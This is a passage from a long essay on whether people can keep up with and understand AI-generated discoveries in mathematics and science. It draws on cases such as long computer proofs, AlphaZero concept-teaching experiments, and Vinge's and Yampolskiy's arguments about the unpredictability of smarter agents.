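He expects AI to improve at this, but thinks a proof can also be written too smoothly. When people write up an argument, they leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. A polished AI text may be pleasant to read but difficult to learn from, because it can make the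 hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

This objection applies more strongly to a finished text than to a conversation. A reader can ask an AI system which step is hardest, or ask it to explain the same step in five different ways, which isn't possible with a printed paper. The system still has to identify what people find difficult, and companies rarely publish the false starts that led to a proof. Tao learned some key ideas of the September blowup proofs from Buckmaster by telephone, and called it a refreshing change from communicating through AI. But in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers in October to explore some recent number theory arguments with AI, as an experiment in using it to improve human understanding.

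Weinreich's more basic objection is that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves, so someone who only reads an AI's explanation will miss much of the benefit. He compares such a reader to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed a win and a loss, or two draws, without understanding either game.

His example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone can verify it by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao posted a "digestion" of it on his blog, and Weinreich points out that, by Tao's own account, an AI generated the thoughts in the post. Their source matters less than Weinreich suggests. Students can understand a proof they learn from a textbook, although the thoughts in it are somebody else's. They understand it if they can explain it and use it without the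 book, and Weinreich gives no reason to think that Tao could not do the same with the counterexample.

People have caught up with several other AI results quickly. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the AI's ideas for minimum spanning trees before posting their paper, so they almost certainly understood most of the algorithm by then. McBurnett lists several aids to understanding the Riemann proof that appeared within ten days. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states exactly which steps are taken on trust. Rubinstein followed his 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. The company Axiom extended the method to families of number fields, though its results still depend on three published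 theorems.

These are some of the year's most famous results, so they attracted far more attention than ordinary theorems do. A count of how many of OpenAI's October results somebody outside the company can now explain would be much better evidence. The cases also differ in how much background a reader needs. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematicians who hadn't learned much of that couldn't follow even an ideal explanation.

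A superintelligence would presumably teach far better than present systems. But if its teaching let people learn ten times faster, and output kept doubling every year, the gain would offset only a little over three years of growth. To keep the share of results people understand from falling, explanations would have to keep improving as fast as output grew. The best hope is theory, because one general theorem can replace a thousand separate results. Students now learn in a year of calculus what once took mathematicians generations to work out. Tao thinks AI can speed up this last stage of the pipeline least, because mathematicians have to agree on which theory to teach.

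### Verified but not understood

The falling share of results that people understand is a problem only if they need to understand science as well as use it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that they do. It describes an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. The paper argues that people should use the oracle's answers, including its vaccines, but that nobody could say why a vaccine worked, or carry on with the science if the oracle disappeared.

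Heidari and Mohseni, of Carnegie Mellon University, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their argument does not depend on the faults of present systems. They think one indispensable aim of science is a lasting, shared human understanding of the world. In their view, no individual has to understand everything, but some people must be able to explain and challenge a finding, and must keep the skills to do so without relying on a particular AI system.

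Some researchers call a finding "verified" once people have confirmed it by methods their field accepts, and "understood" only when the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper reporting an AI's discovery should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Later papers should say when they rely on a finding that nobody understands, so that such findings do not spread through the literature unnoticed.

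Heidari and Mohseni argue that a verified finding is only potential progress until people understand it. The rival view, which they attribute to the philosopher Alexander Bird, is that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so every verified finding is progress. Their reasons are practical as well as philosophical. People who understand a system can notice when it fails, and a society cannot properly debate what to do with things that none of its members understand.

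### Anaesthesia, lithium and trust in experts

If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, 30,000 people would die while doctors waited three years for an explanation of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use any treatment that had succeeded in trials, with the label "not yet understood", while researchers looked for the reason it works. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without one.

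Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another. In an emergency, they would let AI run the research and interpret the results by itself, but only if the stakes were exceptional and there was a democratic decision, open disclosure, and a promise to study the results later.

Both treatments show that people can safely use what they don't fully understand, but partial understanding has made the treatments safer. Doctors don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, so they can predict that dehydration or a sudden low-salt diet may raise the lithium in a patient's blood to a poisonous level. Some anaesthetics trigger a rare inherited reaction that used to kill most patients who had it. Researchers traced the reaction to an uncontrolled release of calcium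 in the muscles, and a drug that blocks this release has helped bring the death rate below 10 per cent.

In both cases, understanding how the treatment could go wrong improved safety more than understanding why it works. A label that shows only whether anyone can explain a result would mark lithium as not understood, although doctors understand enough about it to prevent most poisonings. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, and their label would be more useful if it showed those degrees.

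Another objection is that scientists already depend on knowledge they don't have. Few physicists can derive all the results that their instruments rely on. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI is no different and requires only a record of reliability. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a physicist trusts an engineer, somebody in the community still understands the instrument and can answer questions about it, but there is no such person when only an AI system understands a result.

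This reply is weaker than it looks, because people can question an AI system too, and it will keep answering for longer than most engineers would. But they might have no independent way to test its answers, and they can't hold it responsible for them. Heidari and Mohseni admit that there would be less need for human checks if people could verify that an AI system shared their aims. Their argument would then rest on the value of understanding for its own sake and on people's right to govern themselves.

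### Whether an unreadable derivation is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede go further and deny that the Riemann code is a proof in the full sense. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and must give people insight. A proof that does this gives each mathematician a reason to believe the theorem without relying on another person's word. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually defend such proofs by saying that they could, in principle, be turned into complete formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may need a different ideal now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk.

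The opposing view is that people know a theorem is true once a trustworthy checker has accepted it, whatever they call the derivation. This is surely right as a claim about knowledge. Several independent programs accepted the Riemann proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them again, whereas most published theorems rest on the judgment of one or two referees. Even Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge.

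Mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that a theorem is true. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls PYTHIAGORA, a machine Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999 that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Rav thought proofs would still be valuable if such a machine existed, because they contain methods and connections that mathematicians use elsewhere. That is why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true.

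A Lean proof offers more than Rav's machine, since its code contains the methods and people can extract them. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program checked more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. People understand the programs that check the Riemann proof and know its strategy in outline, but nobody has followed all the steps.

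If somebody does follow such a derivation, De Toffoli and Duede will have to change their verdict, even though the code will be the same. Whether something is a "proof" in their sense therefore depends partly on its readers, and an unintelligible derivation may be a proof they have not finished reading.

### Learning from an alien civilisation

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer are more optimistic about the backlog, and think scientists could end up with more interesting work than they have now. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they ask what scientists would do if aliens landed who already knew everything that people hope to discover. People would first have to learn to communicate with the aliens. Learning what the aliens knew might then proceed in stages and take generations, and some of it might not overlap with human knowledge at all.

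De Toffoli and Duede report that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But according to Nautilus, more people play chess today than ever before, and the best players use chess programs as coaches.

Chess is good evidence that people stay curious after machines surpass them and can learn from a stronger machine, but not that they keep up with it. Chess players don't need to keep up, because they play one another and nobody's safety depends on understanding a chess program's moves, as it might with a medicine or bridge designed by a machine.

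The aliens also differ from AI in that they arrive with everything already discovered. People would make substantial progress in understanding a fixed body of knowledge after a few generations of study. AI systems would keep making discoveries, and if they did so faster than people learned, people would fall further behind every year, even if they worked hard and enjoyed it.

People would then have to choose what to learn first. Heidari and Mohseni would begin with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect what people should pursue. The Riemann proof qualifies because hundreds of theorems depend on it, although an error is very unlikely. A drug that millions take without anyone knowing why it works would come before it, and most of OpenAI's October manuscripts could wait.

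## Whether some discoveries would be beyond any human understanding

Deciding what to learn first assumes that people could learn any of it. The backlog described so far comes from a shortage of time and attention, which more readers or better teachers would ease. A stronger claim is that some truths or designs are beyond every human being, however long they study and however good the teaching is. It can mean three different things:

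1. The explanation is too long for anyone to hold in mind or get through in a lifetime.
2. The explanation uses concepts that human minds can't form.
3. No short explanation exists, only a mass of detail.

Extra memory or a longer life would help people follow an explanation that is otherwise too long, but not one that uses concepts they can't form. If no short explanation exists, a superintelligence doesn't have one either, though it may be able to keep all the detail in mind.

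*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether people understand a machine's discovery, which is whether they can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before the machine taught it to them. Passing the test shows that the discovery was within human reach, but people who fail might have succeeded with a better teacher or another ten years of study. The claim that a particular discovery is beyond any human understanding is therefore much easier to refute than to confirm.

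### Short statements with enormous proofs

Logicians can prove that some short statements have no short proof in a given system. Kurt Gödel published the basic result, now called the speed-up theorem, in 1936. The usual example involves Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros:

*This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

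The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the statement did have a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also prove the opposite by checking that proof symbol by symbol, and so would contradict itself. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can also prove the statement, by listing every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them proves it. Nobody could write that proof down, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

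The argument in the last paragraph took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. A stronger system that includes this assumption as an axiom therefore has a short proof of the same statement. Gödel showed that the difference in length can be arbitrarily large. For any computable function f, some theorem has a proof of k symbols in the stronger system but none shorter than f(k) symbols in the weaker one.

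Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to themselves. One concerns trees, which are branching diagrams of points with no loops. For some number n, every sequence of n trees in which the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, contains a tree that fits inside a later one. The number of symbols in the shortest proof of this in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below, but stronger axioms allow a short proof.

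Stronger systems have theorems with enormous proofs too. If a computable function bounded the length of every theorem's shortest proof, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this. A superintelligence would face the same limit, but it might be much better at finding new axioms that make proofs short. People would need a reason to believe those axioms. They have good reasons to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the reasons for a machine's axiom might be very long.

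### What a long proof shows

Percy Heawood proved in 1890, in about a page, that five colours are enough for any map. Appel and Haken's proof that four are enough needed a computer program to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced the number to 633 in the 1990s, but every known proof still needs a computer, fifty years after the first. Enayat connects this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a proof must be "surveyable", meaning that people can take it in well enough to recognise and reproduce it.

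In a more extreme case in 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² (such as 3, 4 and 5) all have the same colour. They found that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, but the researchers reduced the problem to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The resulting proof takes up 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it.

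People understand the method, but they can't learn from the proof why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. The trillion cases may be the only reason, or there may be a one-page argument that nobody has found. A long proof only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel did it in six. The Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days.

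A computer can also produce an enormous proof of something obvious. If 1,001 letters go into 1,000 pigeonholes, some pigeonhole gets at least two. Many automated solvers are based on a simple form of reasoning called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that even the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole fact grows exponentially with the number of pigeonholes.

Length also need not prevent understanding, because mathematicians don't hold a whole proof in mind. They break it into lemmas, and once they have checked a lemma, they treat it as a single fact. At 20 pages a day, a person could read about 365,000 pages in fifty years, so even the 60,000-page prose draft of the Riemann proof would fit into a career. Length would put a discovery out of reach only if its shortest explanation ran to millions of pages and couldn't be divided into parts that made sense separately. Nobody has shown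 that any important theorem is like this.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the human mind may be "cognitively closed" to some facts, because it can't form the concepts needed to understand them. Monkeys can form concepts that rats can't, and people have concepts that monkeys never will, such as the concept of an electron. Human brains also evolved, so it would be surprising if they were the first without such limits.

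McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it. Introspection reveals experiences but not the brain, the senses reveal the brain but not experiences, and reasoning from observations of the brain leads only to more physical concepts. So people may never grasp the property, although another kind of mind might find it simple.

McGinn's argument assumes that concept formation is a fixed biological ability, like the range of colours an eye can see. The comparison with animals is weak, because no monkey can ask what an electron is. People can state questions they can't answer, write down partial answers and leave them to others. Mathematics also lets people reason about things they can't picture. Nobody can visualise a space of 16,000 dimensions, but students learn to calculate in one. Physicists developed the concepts of electromagnetic fields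 and quantum states although nothing they observed looked like either. McGinn could reply that those are still physical concepts and consciousness is different, but then his argument gives little reason to expect cognitive closure in physics or biology.

Jedlička thinks scientists may find some theories that future AI produces implausible or unintelligible, and compares this with the reception of Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Biologists largely ignored Mendel's work from 1866 until 1900. Schoolchildren now learn it, so the example shows that people can be slow to accept an idea, but it doesn't show that some ideas are beyond human understanding.

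The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He says people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can. With enough time and memory, a simple computer can run any program that a powerful one can, and so can a person with pencil and paper. Deutsch concludes that no machine can think in a way that people can't. The only differences are speed and memory, and technology can supply both. He adds that calling part of the world inexplicable is, in effect, believing in the supernatural.

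The weak point in Deutsch's argument is his assumption that anyone who can carry out a computation can understand it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, evaluates a position using roughly 1.5 billion multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds would need nearly 500 years, and would end up with a number but no idea why the position was good. Deutsch could reply that this person is only acting as the hardware, and that understanding comes from creating an explanation. But the proof that computers are universal doesn't show that people can create every explanation, and nobody has proved that they can. Deutsch also assumes that people can add as much memory as they need. If a theory takes a hundred times the memory of a human brain, people without implants can't understand it, which is what the strong claim says.

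Much of the dispute is over whether a person can reach every concept from familiar ones in steps that can be learned. If so, the only obstacle is the number of steps. But if some concept requires a step that no human can take, McGinn is right that the concept is closed to humans, even with a teacher.

### Systems with no compact theory

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. A large weather simulation is an example, since nobody could follow its quintillions of arithmetic steps.

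People can understand a system without knowing every element of it if the details have a good summary. Nobody could follow each of the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but a schoolbook formula relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature accurately enough for most purposes.

Most possible data have no compact theory, meaning a description much shorter than the data themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by that much. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent system of axioms can't prove, for any particular string beyond a certain size, that it has no shorter description. A superintelligence that failed to find a compact theory would therefore usually be unable to prove that none exists.

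Nature is far more orderly than random strings, but biology may be less orderly than physics, because evolution keeps whatever works, tidy or not. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. If every pair interacted in its own way, the complete theory would be a table with 200 million entries. In yeast, Michael Costanzo and colleagues tested about 23 million double mutants and reported in 2016 that about 900,000 pairs of genes affected each other's function. The genes fell into groups that do similar jobs, so biologists could summarise much of the list, but some of the rest may have no summary. An AI system could use the whole table to choose a drug, and the full explanation for its choice might be thousands of small effects that happen to add up.

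### Chiang's thought experiment

Ted Chiang's *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story published in *Nature* in June 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, humans last submitted original research 25 years ago. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than other people and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' papers, take their devices apart to see how they work, and observe their laboratories from a distance.

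The story supports the strong claim less than it seems to, because the metahumans make little effort to teach. If they answered questions all day, as AI systems do, the interpreters would become students. If those students still failed to understand, the cause would be something other than neglect.

If the new physics took 30 years to learn, even with excellent teaching, a few people would understand it by the end of their careers. If it took 300 years, nobody would, even if every lesson were easy. Ten groups of specialists could each master a tenth of the course and explain their own part, but no one would see how it all fitted together. Whether people understood the theory would then depend on whether a community can understand something that none of its members understands.

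The editorial also suggests a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary adult to the metahuman level, so the disagreement is partly about who counts as human. If someone took the therapy and understood everything, Deutsch could count that as a human success, since he treats speed and memory as things people can add. Someone who meant the strong claim to be about unaltered brains would not count it.

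Enayat worries about something closer to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which generations of scientists found an academic discipline to study a living ocean on another planet and largely fail to understand it. The ocean never explains itself, and nobody knows whether it wants anything. An AI system trained on human writing is much easier to question, though a distant successor might be less so.

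### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best experiment on the subject, in which researchers took concepts from a superhuman machine and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters. All four were current or former holders of world championship titles.

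AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in this space, written as a vector v. They compared each plan that AlphaZero chose with worse plans it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

where z⁺ stands for the network's numbers along the chosen plan and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Such a vector measures something that AlphaZero brings about by choosing the plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

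They then filtered the candidates. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of it. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A concept also had to be new, meaning that vectors from AlphaZero's games captured it better than vectors from human games did. This removed 27 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

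Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The scores count how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
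| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first using the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance created a small weakness that later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile.

All four players improved, by about 9 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the spread of results gives an error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than they report. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers acknowledge that players may simply have learned to look for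 stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players this experienced.

The experiment shows that some of a machine's concepts are new to the best human experts but can be learned in a few sessions. It can't show that this is true of all of them, because the researchers selected teachable ones. The grandmasters also learned to use concepts that nobody can define, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of one concept have in common. The players therefore showed a practical understanding of the concepts without being able to explain them.

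Chess is a favourable case for human understanding because the rules fit on a page, people have studied the game for centuries, and AlphaZero's ideas mostly combine familiar ones, such as sacrifices and control of space, in unfamiliar ways. A new theory in biology might need words that don't exist yet. However, there is some evidence that human and machine concepts overlap widely. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network learned to represent many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

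A later study of a different chess network suggests the opposite. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien. But the deeper layers may have dropped information that was no longer needed for choosing a move, and what remains could still be comprehensible.

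### Learning from machines since then

People can learn some strategies that they would almost never find on their own. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy is to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. A learning program found this strategy within five minutes, but only one of the 600 people in groups without machines did. In 15 other groups, the first generation of players included three machines. Later generations were all human, and each learned by watching a player from the one before. The strategy survived through all four later generations in nine of these groups. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players in those later generations could describe it in writing.

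Anyone can understand the strategy once it is stated in a sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult ideas. But it does show that people's failure to think of an idea for centuries is poor evidence that they couldn't understand it.

Professional Go is a harder case with a longer record. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured tension, their term for how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, most sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016, and is now close to the level in games between strong programs. But the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. High tension also doesn't by itself show understanding, since beginners and random moves produce even more. Cerioli and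 colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to the limits of human working memory, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the professionals have grasped the programs' style and lack only the capacity to keep up with it, as Deutsch would predict.

Other researchers are trying to name machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for them, as they once needed "doomscroll". In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to a small language model, trained only the numbers representing those words, and then asked the model what they meant. One invented word made the model answer in a single sentence, and the model suggested "lack" as one synonym for it. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 43 sentences to 16, and the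 same request shortened a larger model's replies too. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". People wouldn't normally associate "lack" with short answers, but a simple experiment showed that the concept behind it was only brevity, so a strange vocabulary can hide ordinary ideas.

A language model can also act as the teacher. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes how a model might teach a superhuman chess concept by giving examples and using quizzes to find gaps in the student's knowledge. The model would finally test whether the student could recognise the concept in new positions. The grandmasters had no such help and could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves.

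AlphaFold would be a good test of whether people can learn what an AI has discovered. Brinkmann and colleagues class its discoveries about protein folding as unlearnable so far, because it predicts shapes at a superhuman level and people have gained no new intuitions from it. That may be because folding has no compact theory, because people can't form the right concepts, or because nobody has tried hard enough to teach them. If biologists with an AI tutor began to predict shapes they couldn't predict before, the last explanation would be right. If they kept failing as the tutors improved, the first two would become more likely.

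## Why a smarter agent's inventions cannot be predicted, and what still can

People can often understand an idea that they could never have foreseen. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, met this problem early in his career. In 1962, in his last year at school, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. As Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, his younger sister thought the plot dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee's story first, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, eventually bought it. Vinge never wrote the story about the man. When he tried something similar, Campbell sent a rejection letter, which he quotes in a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Arbital is a reference site, and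 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of its articles on AI.)

An author can say that a character is brilliant, but has to come up with the character's ideas himself. He can borrow ideas from real scientists if the character is no smarter than they are, but Vinge had no one to borrow a superhuman's ideas from.

At an AI conference in 1982, Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to a black hole, from which very little information gets out. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, he explains that Mark Twain would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two of arriving, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought people would be in the goldfish's position once superhuman intelligence arrived. But Twain's case shows that the future is much easier to understand than to predict, since he could have learned what antibiotics and computers do even though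 he couldn't have foreseen either.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge applied the writers' difficulty to real history. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science fiction writers had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. He still made a few predictions about what lay beyond it, including that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

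### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the reasoning behind Campbell's letter. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict its moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't either, and they had to accept this to build a program that played better than they did.

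The argument rules out predicting every move Deep Blue makes, but a good amateur could still predict many of them. Some positions have only one sensible reply, such as recapturing a queen. An amateur who guessed right 90 per cent of the time would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of predicting all of Deep Blue's moves in a 40-move game. They would miss about four moves in a typical game, probably including the ones that make Deep Blue the stronger player.

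### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument from chess to everything a superintelligence might do:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
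4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy applies this only to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and accepts that people might still do better than chance. The third step is the weakest. Someone with two identical calculators can use one to predict the other perfectly without being any good at arithmetic. A reader on Arbital makes the same point about chess, asking whether a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. As with AlphaZero's calculations, this would take far longer than a lifetime. A second copy of Deep Blue would remove the delay and let anyone predict the first, so Arbital's version of the principle requires that the predictor have no machine to help.

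A copy of a superintelligence would be much less useful to a forecaster. A forecaster who runs the copy to find out what the original will invent gets the invention itself, and no earlier than a superintelligence can produce it. So the possibility of running a copy refutes the proof as Yampolskiy words it, but it doesn't help anyone describe the inventions before a superintelligence exists.

Given enough time, people could reach the conclusions of some superhuman minds by ordinary thinking. Vinge calls these minds, which are only faster than a person's, "weakly superhuman". One that was a million times faster would do a year's human thinking in about half a minute. He contrasts this with a "strongly superhuman" mind, and asks whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. If it wouldn't, a person might never reach a strongly superhuman mind's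 insights except by carrying out its calculations by rote.

Yampolskiy also cites two results from computer science, but they support his argument less than they seem to. Rice's theorem shows that no method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in some given way. This is true however intelligent the programs are, and people can still prove things about a particular program, such as that it will only make legal chess moves. Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict what some of these programs will do in outline without following every detail.

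### Recognising a design and producing it

A forecaster might hope to recognise good designs without being able to invent them. People often can, as AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices showed.

To predict a design, though, the forecaster needs a list of candidates that includes it. A chess position offers a short list of moves that are hard to judge. Lean makes mathematical proofs easy to check, but there are far too many candidates to search, since 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ different strings. A forecaster with both a short list and a reliable test could find the design by testing each candidate, and so could have produced it without the machine. Being able to recognise good designs is therefore very useful once a machine has proposed one, but it helps little in predicting what the machine will propose.

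People may also fail to recognise a good design. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand why running cold river water over the walls might help, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. They would still feel the cold air if somebody switched one on. A test can show people that a design works even when they can't tell by looking at it.

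Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. He calls it "strongly" uncontainable when it can use facts they don't know to win in ways they wouldn't recognise in advance. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

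Surprise is also poor evidence of superior intelligence. A program that is worse than people overall can surprise them by searching where they rarely look. So experts' surprise when AI overturned conjectures in 2026 doesn't by itself show that the systems were better mathematicians.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who can't predict a chess player's moves can still meaningfully call that player better, because they can predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move for either of them in any given position. But he also predicts that Kasparov will win, and the result can prove him wrong.

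Arbital illustrates the contrast with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. On every turn, RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities for Deep Blue. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose badly.

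These forecasts are consistent because the probability of a move doesn't include how good the move is. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and you can't tell which is which. Deep Blue can. From your point of view:

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each particular move | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of choosing the winning move | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of getting three such choices right | 100% | 1 in 8,000 |
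| Likely reason for a move you thought very improbable | It saw something you missed | It drew a bad move |

If you give a move a 5 per cent chance of being played by Deep Blue, that figure reflects your uncertainty about which move wins, whereas the same figure for RandomBlue reflects that it chooses at random. Any move Deep Blue plays is probably good, so an unexpected one makes you less hopeful of winning, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue makes you more hopeful.

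The difference exists because your computing power is limited. If you could calculate every line of play to the end, you would know which move wins and give it a probability of 100 per cent. RandomBlue would then play that move every time and be as strong as Deep Blue. Real forecasters can't do this, so they are less sure what a smarter agent will do and more sure what it will achieve, a state called Vingean uncertainty on Arbital.

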